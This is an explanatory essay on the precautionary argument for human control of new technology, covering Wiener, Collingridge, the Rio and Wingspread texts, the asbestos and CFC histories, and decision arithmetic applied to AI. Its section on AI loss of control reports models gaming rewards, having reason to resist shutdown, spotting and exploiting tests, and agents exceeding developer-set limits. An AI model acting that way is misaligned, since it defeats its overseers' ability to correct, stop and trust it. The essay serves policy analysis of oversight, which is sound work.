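# Keeping humans in control when experimenting with new technologies: the precautionary argument applied to AI

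## What is the precautionary argument for keeping humans in control?

The precautionary argument for human control holds that people should introduce new technologies in ways that let them watch the effects, reconsider, and change or stop the technology. Makers and regulators often cannot foresee what a technology will do once many people depend on it, and some of the damage may be permanent. Human control here means people's practical ability to understand, change and stop a technology. The idea is best established in environmental and health policy, where governments have adopted it as the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which a serious threat can justify protective action before scientists have confirmed the harm. The same reasoning now appears in debates on artificial intelligence (AI), though people applied it to learning machines before the environmental principle existed.

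Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. New technologies have effects that nobody foresaw. This is a factual claim.
2. Some of those effects are serious, and some are irreversible: later action cannot undo them, or can do so only at prohibitive cost. Irreversibility is a matter of fact. Seriousness is partly a value judgment.
3. Much of the knowledge about a technology's effects comes only with its use. This is a factual claim.
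4. Avoiding serious and irreversible harm is worth some delay, expense and lost benefit. This is a value judgment.
5. People should therefore use a new technology only in ways that they can observe, reassess repeatedly, and change or stop. This is a recommendation, and it needs both the facts and the value judgment above it.

Someone could accept every factual claim in the list and still press ahead because they think the benefits are large or that people can pay for repairs later. The recommendation also assumes that people should be in charge. Speed cannot be the reason, since an automatic cut-out can stop a machine faster than any person. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), a guide to the use of precaution in European policy, suggests one reason when it describes choosing an acceptable level of risk as "an eminently political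 responsibility". On that view, a device may stop the machine, but people who answer to others should decide what counts as too dangerous.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The kind of control that helps depends on how much people know about what could happen. A gambler who bets on a fair die faces risk, because she knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Someone who takes a job at a new restaurant faces uncertainty, because he knows it may prosper or close within the year but can't reliably estimate the probability of either. A family that moves to a country none of them has seen faces ignorance, because they will have some problems there that they could not have foreseen.

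There are well-tried methods for dealing with risk. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, an article on the oversight of potentially dangerous research, gives risk-benefit assessment a significant role where people can describe the outcomes and probabilities straightforwardly and agree on them. Environmental lawyers make a similar distinction between prevention and precaution. *A comparative study on the governance approaches for biotechnological risks* explains that prevention deals with harm whose causes people understand or whose probability they can quantify, so it is poorly suited to scientific uncertainty.

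Ignorance is the hardest condition to plan for. An engineer who knows the hazard can build a guard against it, such as a smoke alarm or a pressure valve, but nobody can do this for a hazard that nobody has thought of. The precautionary argument therefore calls for watching for surprises and keeping the means to stop, whereas an ordinary safety analysis would end in a list of safeguards.

### Three levels of control

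An operator controls one running system, as when a driver steers a car or an office worker watches an AI program place orders and can stop it. This kind of control is human supervision. A developer controls what gets made and released. In AI, this means deciding how to train a model, who may use the finished model, and whether to withdraw it. Public authorities use licences, limits and bans to control whether and how anyone may use the technology.

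Strong control at one level does not make up for weak control at another. Cars needed both brakes that let drivers avoid crashes and a government ban on leaded petrol, because neither measure could replace the other.

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) focuses mainly on the operator. Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who wrote *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in animals and machines. He disputed the belief that people can interfere at any time with a machine they have built. His evidence came from checkers (draughts) programs that reviewed past games and adjusted the weight they gave to features of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of play, such a program could beat the person who had written it.

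Wiener argued that people may eventually work out every element of such a machine's behaviour, but that by then the machine may have finished its task and their criticism would come too late to matter. He compared this to a driver whose car hits a wall before he can react to what he senses.

Wiener also used two neurological conditions to distinguish two ways of losing control. A paralysed patient cannot move, while a patient with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand because he gets no signals about the position of his body. An off switch helps only with something like paralysis, because an operator who has the switch may not know when to use it until it is too late. In one of Wiener's examples, which involves no great speed, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before he learns that he should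 have stopped production six months earlier.

Wiener concluded from this that if a machine acts too quickly and irreversibly for people to interrupt it, the purpose they put into it must be the one they really want, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". The less people can interfere later, the more exactly they must get the purpose right beforehand. In 1960 the working examples were board games, and much of the rest was extrapolation. But having a switch is different from knowing when to use it, however capable the machine is.

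### Distant effects and the dilemma of control

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave an ethical reason for giving up present benefits to avoid lasting harm. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that technology had extended the effects of human action so far that ethics must consider even the distant ones. He proposed a duty to act only in ways compatible with the continuation of genuine human life on earth.

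Concern for later generations does not always favour holding back, though. Koplin, Gyngell and Savulescu (2019), in *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle*, discuss heritable changes to human genes and point out that benefits such as better health can also last for an indefinite number of generations. They also argue that future people's inability to consent to the dangers is not decisive, since future people cannot consent to any of the decisions that shape their world. Jonas's duty therefore applies most strongly to harms that threaten the continuation of human life. For lesser harms, people still have to compare what they would pass on by acting with what they would pass on by holding back.

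In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston in Britain, argued that a society can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if it knows about them and can still change the technology. These conditions seldom hold at the same time, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but know too little about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are clear, changing the technology has become slow and expensive.

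*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the motor car. In 1908 people could easily have changed the car's design and use, but nobody could have anticipated air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Today the undesired effects are easy to see, but change is hard because other technologies have grown up around the car, and people can't alter one without altering many.

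Collingridge thought better forecasting was hopeless and looked for decisions that are easy to correct. People can discover a mistake in such a decision quickly and cheaply, and the damage is small and can be repaired quickly and cheaply too. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, add other remedies from his work, such as keeping several technical options open to avoid relying on any one technology. By the same reasoning, a system of many small units is more flexible than one that depends on a few very large ones.

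Collingridge admitted that this flexibility is expensive, and Croy bases his main objection on that. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution, so nobody could have said how much was worth spending to make correction easier. The certainty that mistakes will happen does not justify the expense either, because the mistakes may turn out to be trivial or rare. When a problem is urgent, as in the search for a cure for AIDS, a less flexible course may be just as reasonable. Croy proposes a milder rule, that people should always include some options that are easy to correct among the alternatives they develop.

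The objection is sound against anyone who argues from surprise alone, which is why the precautionary argument also needs the claim that some effects are serious and irreversible. The objection has less force when people have some reason to expect severe harm. Croy concedes this, since he accepts slow development and correctable designs once experience allows people to predict the dangers. The hard cases are those where the harm could be severe but people still have little experience with the technology.

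### The precautionary principle in three texts

Environmental policy-makers developed the precautionary principle for cases of this kind. The name is a translation of the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*, a term from the 1970s, when German lawmakers acted against substances they suspected of damaging the environment, even though the evidence was inconclusive.

The best-known international wording of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation. States are to apply this approach "according to their capabilities", and the principle does not specify which measures they must take.

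A stricter statement came out of a January 1998 meeting of 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators, activists and others at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation. The statement, which appears in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity raises threats of harm to human health or the environment. It does not require the harm to be serious or the measures to be cost-effective. It puts the burden of proof on the proponent of the activity, and calls for an open and democratic process that includes those who might be affected and examines the full range of alternatives, "including no action".

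The European Commission turned the precautionary principle into a procedure. Officials first identify possible harmful effects and obtain as complete a scientific evaluation as they can. They apply the principle only if that evaluation leaves the danger too uncertain to determine. Decision-makers may then choose measures ranging from funding research or informing the public to a total ban, or they may do nothing. Any measure must be proportionate to the chosen level of protection, treat comparable situations alike, and be consistent with earlier measures in similar circumstances. Decision-makers must also examine the benefits and drawbacks of acting and of not acting.

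The Commission's position on how long precautionary measures should last comes closest to the argument for human control. The measures are provisional and stay in force as long as the scientific data remain incomplete or inconclusive and the risk is too high to impose on society. How long they last therefore depends mainly on the growth of knowledge, not on a fixed deadline. Research must continue while they are in force, and the authorities must review them as results come in. Without that research, a provisional ban could last indefinitely simply because nobody was looking for the answer. Those who restrict a technology thus have to keep their decision open to correction, much as those who introduce one must under the argument for human control.

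### Weak and strong versions, and three readings

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel describes how earlier philosophers divided the principle into conditions about harm, knowledge and a remedy. The Rio, Wingspread and Commission texts all fit this pattern.

| Text | Threat | State of knowledge | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Less than full scientific certainty | Do not postpone cost-effective measures |
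| Wingspread statement | Harm to human health or the environment | Some causes and effects not fully established | Take precautionary measures; the proponent bears the burden of proof |
| European Commission | Potentially dangerous effects on the environment or on human, animal or plant health | Evaluation leaves the risk too uncertain to determine | Choose a proportionate response and review it as knowledge grows |

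The precautionary principle has weaker and stronger versions. Under a weak version, uncertainty about a serious threat does not excuse inaction. A strong version requires precaution against any serious environmental hazard that is scientifically plausible. Steel reports that critics call weak versions trivial, and call strong ones incoherent because precautions can do harm too.

Koplin and colleagues divide versions of the precautionary principle into negative ones, which only rule out a bad argument against precaution, and positive ones, which call for precautions and range from very mild to extreme. Their standard example of a negative principle is the Rio Declaration. They concede that its wording may be philosophically empty but defend it as useful in practice, because scientific uncertainty did delay action on lead, asbestos and cigarette smoke.

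Many scholars class the Wingspread statement as strong. *Social Listening and its Issues* disputes the label, arguing that a general principle always operates alongside other legal principles and tests. The statement's wording gives this some support, since a "precautionary measure" can be modest and the participants wanted alternatives to be compared. The statement is still stricter than Rio, because it does not require the threatened harm to be serious and it reverses the burden of proof.

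Philosophers also disagree about what kind of rule the principle is. Suppose a company has built an AI model whose dangers its testers cannot yet gauge. The principle could be a decision rule, which selects an option, such as holding the model back. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of risky experiments, likens the stronger versions to maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The principle could instead be a procedural requirement, which governs how people reach the decision. They might have to assess the dangers, hear those affected and arrange a review, but they could still release the model afterward. Or it could be a rule of evidence, under which people should not accept the model as safe until the tests meet a high standard. According to *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*, the philosopher Martin Peterson confines the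 principle to advice on what to believe, with a preference for false alarms over missed dangers.

The argument for human control best fits the procedural reading of the precautionary principle, since people can observe and review a technology before deciding whether to keep it. *Regulating scientific and technological uncertainty*, which applies the principle to AI and human genomics, likewise treats it as a general guide to policy rather than a definitive decision-making tool. But a purely procedural reading is not enough to support the demand that people be able to stop what they have started. Once a developer has released something that nobody can recall, a later review cannot undo the release. Ruling out such a release, or even requiring stronger reasons before allowing it, already involves choosing between options, so the argument also needs at least a limited decision rule.

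## How often have early warnings been right, and how strong must they be?

In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the American sociologist Robert Merton gave five reasons why actions have effects that nobody foresaw. People act in ignorance, partly because learning more would take time and money that they need for other things. They make errors, for example by assuming that a method will keep working after circumstances have changed. They may want an immediate result so much that they don't consider what else will follow. Their basic values may require an act regardless of its consequences. And a public prediction can fail because people change their behaviour in response to it. For example, Merton argued that Marx's forecast that wealth would pass into fewer hands while the masses grew poorer encouraged workers to organise, which slowed the process.

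Merton also cautioned that unforeseen effects are not necessarily bad. His reasons suggest that surprises are likely, but they don't show how many will be serious or whether anyone could have predicted them. The history of actual warnings is more direct evidence on both questions.

### Asbestos and CFCs, from warning to ban

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collects fourteen histories of hazards. The contributors had to say when the first credible scientific warning came, what regulators and others did about it, what resulted from their action or inaction, and what later decision-makers could learn.

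Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos* traces one of these histories, mainly in Britain. Miners began digging white asbestos at Thetford in Canada in 1879, and within 20 years manufacturers were making more than 100 products from it. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust injured workers' lungs and that its particles looked sharp and jagged under a microscope. A year later a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old patient who said he was the only survivor of the ten people working in his part of the factory when he started. Murray told a government inquiry about him in 1906, but added that factories now took considerable trouble over dust, so the disease was less likely. Nobody checked the patient's story, and the inquiry did not recognise asbestos as a cause of industrial disease.

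Britain's Factory Department looked into asbestos in 1912 and 1917 and found too little evidence to justify further action. By 1918 insurance companies in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers. An insurer can turn down a customer on suspicion alone because, unlike an inspector who wants new rules for an industry, it doesn't have to persuade a government.

In 1930, a study by a medical inspector, E. R. A. Merewether, and a factory inspector, C. W. Price, finally persuaded the British government. They studied 363 asbestos workers and found the lung disease asbestosis in 66% of those who had worked with the material for 20 years or more, and in none of those who had worked with it for less than four. In 1931 Britain introduced the world's first rules on asbestos dust. The rules applied only to parts of the manufacturing process and did not cover people who used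 the products, such as insulation workers, who often breathed in more dust. Inspectors brought only two prosecutions under the rules before 1969.

Meanwhile the evidence of harm grew stronger. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll showed that long-serving workers at one factory had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. In 1960 researchers in South Africa reported 47 cases of mesothelioma, a rare and usually fatal cancer, and traced exposure to asbestos in all but two. Some of the victims had been exposed only by playing on waste dumps as children. Britain adopted a full ban in 1998, a hundred years after Deane's report.

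Gee and Greenberg cite a Dutch estimate that the Netherlands would have 52,600 asbestos victims between 1969 and 2030, and that a ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared about 34,000 of them. The estimate may be high because it comes from a study for Greenpeace, but most of the harm clearly came after doctors had good evidence of the danger.

Much of the delay came from what Gee and Greenberg call the "latency lacuna". Asbestos diseases appear 10 to 40 years after exposure. By the time doctors could count the workers harmed by earlier dust levels, factories had cleaner air, and employers could reply that the figures reflected conditions that no longer existed. Nobody could refute this reassurance for another 20 to 40 years. Murray had given the same reassurance in 1906. Healthy old workers also gave a misleading impression of safety. In the 1980s, factory staff pointed Gee to the pensioners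 who came to the annual party, a group that excluded everyone who had died of asbestos diseases.

Bartrip disputes the early part of this history. In *Too little too late*, a study of the 1931 regulations, he accepts that isolated references to the danger appeared from the late 1890s, but argues that there was no compelling medical evidence until the late 1920s and that it seems otherwise only in hindsight. If he is right, Deane's report gave the government reason to investigate but not yet to regulate. His objection does not excuse the neglect after 1931, when the government had its own study and rules but barely enforced the rules.

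Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in spray cans, refrigerators and foams because these gases are so stable. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, warned that this stability would let the gases drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and the chlorine they released would destroy ozone. In 1975 another scientist, Ramanathan, warned that CFCs were also powerful greenhouse gases (Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues, 2021, *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*). Unlike Deane, who had seen sick workers without knowing how the dust harmed them, Molina and Rowland knew how the harm would come about before anyone had observed it.

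The United States was the first large economy to act, banning CFCs in most spray cans. The European Environment Agency dates the ban to 1977, while *Ozone and CFC's*, a set of University of Leicester course notes, dates it to 1978, probably because regulators proposed it in one year and issued the final rule in the next. In 1979 the European Community adopted only a voluntary limit on production. In 1985 Joe Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica, which became known as the ozone hole. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that restricts CFCs, in 1987. Open University course materials note that they did so before anyone had evidence linking the hole to CFCs, or any definitive example of damage to people or ecosystems. Later reviews of the evidence led governments to tighten the treaty.

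An international treaty came 13 years after the warning about CFCs, whereas it took 33 years after Deane's report for even one country to regulate asbestos. Cost explains part of the difference, since CFCs in spray cans were cheap to replace with other propellants. A warning can be right about a harm without predicting its form. The chemists were right that CFCs destroy ozone, but they expected a gradual thinning, and no model had predicted a hole over Antarctica.

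### What the collection leaves out

All fourteen cases in the European Environment Agency's collection are false negatives, hazards that governments and others once took to be harmless. The editors also wanted to include false positives, cases in which people took precautions that proved unnecessary, and asked industry representatives to suggest some. The representatives pointed to an American publication with about 25 examples but would not submit its strongest half-dozen for the book. The editors therefore printed none, though they mention the "millennium bug" in computers as a possible example.

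The millennium bug also shows how hard it is to identify false alarms. Programmers spent years repairing software before 2000, and little went wrong on the day, either because the danger was small or because the repairs worked. If the repairs worked, this is another example of Merton's self-defeating prediction, in which people heed a warning and prevent the harm, so the warning can look mistaken.

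The contributors were not detached observers either, as the editors acknowledge. Farman wrote the chapter on CFCs, and Greenberg had helped to set up the first register of mesothelioma cases. Their involvement matters less than the choice of cases, which includes only warnings that proved right and leaves out those that proved wrong. If scientists and inspectors issued 28 equally credible warnings over the century and only these fourteen were right, the success rate was 50%; if they issued 1,400, it was 1%. Nobody has counted how many such warnings were issued. The histories show that societies can neglect a sound warning for decades, with serious harm, but they don't show how far to trust the next one.

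### False alarms and harmful precautions

In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) collected 88 alleged false positives by searching the science policy literature and interviewing experts on regulation. Only four fitted their definition. One was the 1976 American campaign to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came. The others concerned the sweetener saccharin, irradiated food and a disease of maize. In many of the rest, the hazard was real, scientists had not yet settled the matter, or no government had regulated at all.

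Hansen and Tickner returned to the subject in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, published in the European Environment Agency's second volume in 2013. PreventionWeb, a United Nations website on disaster risk, claims that a precautionary approach is "nearly always beneficial", citing the finding that four of 88 alleged false alarms were in fact false alarms. This finding does not establish the claim, because the 88 cases were examples that critics of precaution had chosen themselves. The share of all precautions that were needless could be higher or lower.

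Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomes the review's attempt to count false alarms but objects that the researchers used questionable criteria and labelled many highly uncertain risks as real. A case that scientists have not resolved is neither a proven false alarm nor a success for precaution. The review still refutes the claim that the record is full of obvious false alarms.

Counting false alarms also misses the harm done by precautions against real dangers. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi studied one such precaution in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, a 2019 working paper. After the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, Japan gradually shut down all its reactors and burned more imported fossil fuel instead. Electricity prices rose, by as much as 38% in some regions. The economists compared regions with larger and smaller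 price increases to estimate how much people cut their electricity use and how many more died in very cold weather as a result. They estimated about 1,280 additional deaths in Japan's 21 largest cities between 2011 and 2014. For comparison, they cite an estimate of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around the plant, and no deaths that could be attributed directly to radiation at that time.

The 21 cities hold only 28% of Japan's population, so the national toll was probably higher. But the estimate depends on separating the effect of prices from other changes after the disaster, including public campaigns to save electricity. Most of the deaths attributed to the accident came from the evacuation, which was itself a precaution, so the comparison is mainly between the deaths caused by two protective measures. Judging the shutdown would require comparing its deaths with those that further accidents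 would have caused had the reactors kept running, which the study does not estimate. The study does show that a precaution can kill many people without anyone noticing at the time, because death certificates don't list electricity prices as a cause.

### How probable must the harm be?

A warning can deserve a response even if it is probably wrong. People insure their houses against fire although very few houses burn down. Simple arithmetic shows how probable a harm must be to justify a precaution.

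Suppose a measure costs C, a harm would cost H, and the harm will happen with probability p if nobody acts. The measure prevents a share e of the harm. Without the measure, the expected loss is pH. With it, people pay C for certain and still face the part of the harm that the measure does not prevent, so the expected loss is C + p(1 − e)H. The measure is worth taking when the second sum is smaller than the first:

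C + p(1 − e)H < pH

Subtracting p(1 − e)H from both sides leaves C < peH, and dividing by eH gives the threshold:

p > C/(eH)

If the measure costs 2, prevents half the harm and the harm would cost 100, then p must exceed 2/(0.5 × 100), or 4%. At 4%, a society that acted on 25 such warnings could expect one to be right and to break even overall. The threshold changes a great deal with the cost of the measure, its effectiveness and the size of the harm.

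| Case | C | e | H | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 2 | 0.5 | 100 | 4% |
| The harm is ten times as great | 2 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.4% |
| The measure prevents only a tenth of the harm | 2 | 0.1 | 100 | 20% |
| The measure costs ten times as much | 20 | 0.5 | 100 | 40% |
| The measure costs a twentieth as much | 0.1 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.2% |

The same evidence can therefore justify a light measure, such as monitoring, but not a burdensome one, such as a ban. People who disagree over whether a danger is "proven enough" often have different measures in mind without saying so.

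The histories show how people get the other terms wrong. C has to include the harm a precaution causes, as the Japanese deaths show. Britain's 1931 rules had a much smaller e than the government supposed, because they did not cover people who used asbestos products. Delay also reduces e, since a ban cannot help people who have already breathed the dust.

The formula also assumes that people can measure lives, money and damaged ecosystems on one scale, and that a 1% chance of losing 100 is no worse than losing 1 for certain. It treats the choice as now or never, so it leaves out the value of waiting for evidence.

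### When nobody knows the probability

A larger difficulty is that nobody knows the probability p for most new technologies. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, imagines a catastrophe whose probability scientists can place only between 0.001% and 10%. If the threshold for acting is 4%, someone who uses a best guess of 1% would reject a precautionary measure, while someone who uses the top of the range, as Hopster recommends for catastrophes, would adopt it. They can agree on every observation and still disagree about who must supply the evidence (the burden of proof) and how strong it must be (the standard of proof).

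Suppose a company wants to sell a new insulating fibre, and the standard of proof is high. If the regulator bears the burden of proof, the fibre stays on sale until somebody proves that it harms people. If the company bears the burden, the fibre stays off the market until the company proves that it is safe, which could take 40 years for a disease as slow as mesothelioma. But a government could also put the burden on the company and set a modest standard, such as passing a fixed series of tests. Shifting the burden therefore amounts to a ban only when nobody can meet the standard.

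A standard of proof that nobody can meet can just as easily favour the product. In 1898 Deane wrote that, in less obvious cases, only reliable comparative statistics on deaths or health would prove injury convincingly, and that she could hardly hope to obtain them for any one factory with the time and opportunity she had. A government that insisted on such proof was in effect allowing the work to continue.

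The asbestos story also shows a practical reason to put the burden of proof on producers, who often hold the evidence. When the American doctor Irving Selikoff asked an asbestos manufacturer for its records, the company refused, and he had to use trade union records instead. The directors of the British manufacturer Turner Brothers, who had commissioned Doll's study, tried to suppress the results. But a producer who must supply the evidence also chooses and presents it, so somebody independent has to check it.

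How strong the evidence must be depends partly on values. Steel describes a well-known argument from the philosophy of science that anyone who accepts a hypothesis has to decide how much evidence is enough, and that this may depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Scientists usually take more care to avoid false positives than false negatives, which makes sense in research because a false finding misleads other researchers. Gee and Greenberg argue that when officials bring the same habit to public health, dangerous products stay on sale.

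Trade law offers an example of a lower standard. France banned asbestos in 1997, with temporary exemptions for some products that had no safer substitute. Canada challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization, whose Appellate Body upheld it in 2001. According to Gee and Greenberg's summary of the ruling, a country need not quantify a risk and may rely on respected scientists even if most of their colleagues disagree. But the evidence against asbestos was overwhelming by then, so the case did not really test how little evidence would have been enough.

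### The test of realistic possibility

If weak evidence can be enough when the harm is great, someone could block any technology by imagining a terrible enough disaster. Philosophers who defend the precautionary principle therefore require a threat to be a realistic possibility. They often call this the de minimis requirement, after the legal maxim that courts should not concern themselves with trifles.

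Hopster argues that the rule "the greater the harm, the less evidence people need" applies only if there are good grounds to take the threat seriously. His example is the fear that 5G networks damage health. The harm would be enormous if the fear were justified, but the fear has no credible scientific basis, so the size of the imagined harm is irrelevant.

Steel does not think a fixed threshold is enough, because a precaution's side effects may also meet it. He lets the required evidence vary. One version of the principle might ban an activity if irreversible harm is merely possible, while another might apply only when there is some scientific evidence, and then require only a feasible substitute. The severity of the measure should match the plausibility and severity of the threat, much as the required probability in the threshold formula depends on C.

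Carter and Peterson (2014), in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, raise a problem for tests that require less evidence when the possible damage is more severe. Someone has to judge the severity, and people with different interests will disagree. The extinction of a species of salmon is a grave loss to an environmental regulator and a minor one to a construction company. If the most worried party decides, nearly everything calls for precaution. If everyone's view counts equally, the result may reflect the balance of interests more than the actual damage. Carter and Peterson find no rule that avoids both outcomes. The problem is real, but it is least serious for the threats that matter most here, because hardly anyone has an interest in a catastrophe that would kill them too.

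Their other problem concerns doubt about the estimate itself. Suppose experts put the chance that a substance causes cancer at one in a billion, but their estimate has only a 1% chance of being right. Multiplying the two numbers gives one in 100 billion, so the less reliable the experts are, the safer the substance appears. Carter and Peterson reply that an unreliable estimate should make people more careful.

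Hopster defends the multiplication, provided that people have already settled on the worst outcome they consider realistic. If the evidence for that outcome turns out to be shaky, he argues, they have less reason to believe in it. This works when the doubt concerns evidence of danger. It does not work when the doubt concerns an assurance of safety, because the multiplication leaves out what happens if the assurance is wrong. Let r be the chance that the experts' estimate is right and q the probability of cancer if it is wrong. The full probability is then

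(r × one in a billion) + (1 − r) × q

With r at 1% and q at one in a thousand, the answer is about one in a thousand, a million times the experts' figure. Hopster himself cites Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, who showed that the chance of a flaw in an analysis can be far larger than the tiny probability the analysis produces. Nobody knows q in such a case, but leaving it out amounts to assuming it is zero.

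### Is losing control of AI a realistic possibility?

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review supported by more than 30 countries, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues describe loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Hopster, writing about the climate, lists several things that help show whether a threat is realistic, and his list suits AI equally well.

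He asks whether scientists understand how the harm would come about. For AI, they partly do. Engineers train a model by rewarding certain results, and the model can learn to get the reward in ways they did not intend. A system that pursues almost any goal also has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. This explains how a conflict with people could start, but the argument still relies on extrapolation to explain how a system would prevail against people trying to stop it.

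Hopster also looks for independent lines of evidence and for precedents. The theoretical argument goes back to Wiener, and experiments now support parts of it. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use and that they find loopholes in the tests. In early 2026, the group judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for a lasting loss of control but were improving in relevant ones, such as working without supervision. There is no precedent for a lasting loss of control, but in several incidents in 2025 and 2026, AI agents exceeded the limits their developers had set.

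The case is weakest on another of his criteria, the level of expert agreement. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 5%. Other respondents were asked about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10%. These numbers are rough, since an outcome with one specific cause cannot be more likely than the same outcome from any AI-related cause. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters with strong track records gave a median of 0.38% to human extinction from AI by 2100.

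Loss of control still passes the test because it has a partly understood mechanism and some experimental support, and many specialists take it seriously, none of which is true of the fear of 5G. But passing the test settles little about which measures to take. Among the measures in the table above that address a harm of 100, a probability of 0.38% justifies only the one with the lowest C, while 10% also justifies the starting example but not the measure with a C of 20. Those values are only illustrations, and someone who counts human extinction as a far greater harm would accept measures with a much higher C on the same evidence. The serious disagreement about AI is therefore over C, e and H as well as p.

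### The evidence dilemma and the dispute over AI policy

AI systems change quickly, but evidence about their risks comes slowly. Bengio and colleagues call the problem this creates for governments the "evidence dilemma". A government may entrench measures that turn out to be useless or harmful if it acts early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if it waits for conclusive evidence.

The dilemma resembles the latency lacuna. Asbestos factories became cleaner, so old evidence could exaggerate the current danger, and employers exploited this. AI models, by contrast, become more capable, so reassuring results from last year's model may understate the danger of this year's. In both cases the evidence is out of date, and demanding conclusive proof favours carrying on.

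In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell value evidence but object to holding regulation to so high a standard of evidence that some risks are overlooked. Harms that are diffuse, slow or unprecedented are especially likely to be neglected, because they are much harder to measure than a model's rate of wrong answers. AI companies also control much of the information and can choose what to disclose. Casper and colleagues note that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay regulation. They conclude that governments should first pass rules that produce evidence, and they list 15 aims for such rules, including model registration, independent risk assessments, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

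In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* in 2025, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that policy should follow scientific understanding instead of hype. They too want policy to speed up the production of evidence. Their proposals include incentives for companies to evaluate models before release, more openness about safety practices, monitoring of harm after release and legal protection for outside researchers who test models in good faith.

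The best argument against precaution concerns the remedy more than the danger. A government may be right that a technology is dangerous and still choose a measure that barely helps. Britain's asbestos rules of 1931 were the first in the world, but they protected the wrong people, in part because researchers had studied factory workers and not the insulation workers who used the product. Japan responded to a nuclear accident by shutting down its reactors, which probably caused deaths. Rules for AI could also fail, for instance by setting tests that companies learn to pass without making their models any safer. Evidence that a measure will work (e) is therefore as important as evidence that the threat is real (p), and alarm about a threat doesn't show that a measure will work.

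Casper and colleagues argue convincingly that the amount of evidence available depends on policy. If Britain had begun surveying workers' health in 1906, when such surveys were already possible, it could have had proof of asbestosis well before 1930. A government that asks for evidence about AI but lets companies withhold it biases the outcome, even if unintentionally.

The two groups agree on more than their titles suggest. Both would make developers disclose more and let outsiders test more. Under the threshold formula, these measures need only weak evidence of danger because they impose little burden. They may also improve later decisions, a benefit the formula leaves out. The groups still disagree about what to do before the evidence arrives. Those who want a high standard of evidence for burdensome rules will let companies keep releasing more capable models in the meantime. Others think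 the harm could be irreversible, so they will want at least some restrictions during the research and accept that a few may prove unnecessary.

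## Is precaution a coherent rule for making decisions?

The threshold formula compares one protective measure with doing nothing. Most people who argue for human control want something between full use and a ban, so they need a rule that can compare at least three options. Suppose a company has built a technology that is either benign or harmful, and nobody can yet tell which. The company can release it fully, abandon it, or run a contained trial, in which use is limited, can be stopped, and can do only a small amount of harm. The table gives the value of each outcome to everyone affected, in arbitrary units, and scores the options in four ways.

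| Option | Payoff if benign | Payoff if harmful | Expected value at a 10% chance of harm | Worst payoff | Largest regret | Lowest expected value if the chance is 2% to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | +20 | −150 | 3 | −150 | 150 | −31 |
| Contained trial | +12 | −5 | 10.3 | −5 | 8 | 6.9 |
| Abandonment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The expected value of an option is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. With a 10% chance of harm, full release is worth (0.9 × 20) − (0.1 × 150) = 3 and the trial is worth (0.9 × 12) − (0.1 × 5) = 10.3, so someone who maximises expected value runs the trial. Full release would have the highest expected value if the chance of harm were below about 5%, and abandonment would if it were above about 71%.

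People who follow maximin compare only the worst payoff of each option, so they abandon the technology, because 0 is better than −5 or −150. Hansson (1997), in *The Limits of Precaution*, treats maximin as a possible formal version of the precautionary principle. Its advantage is that people don't need to know any probabilities, only which outcomes are worse than others. But people who follow it ignore most of what they do know. Even if the trial could bring a benefit of 12 million instead of 12, they would still abandon the technology to avoid a possible loss of 5.

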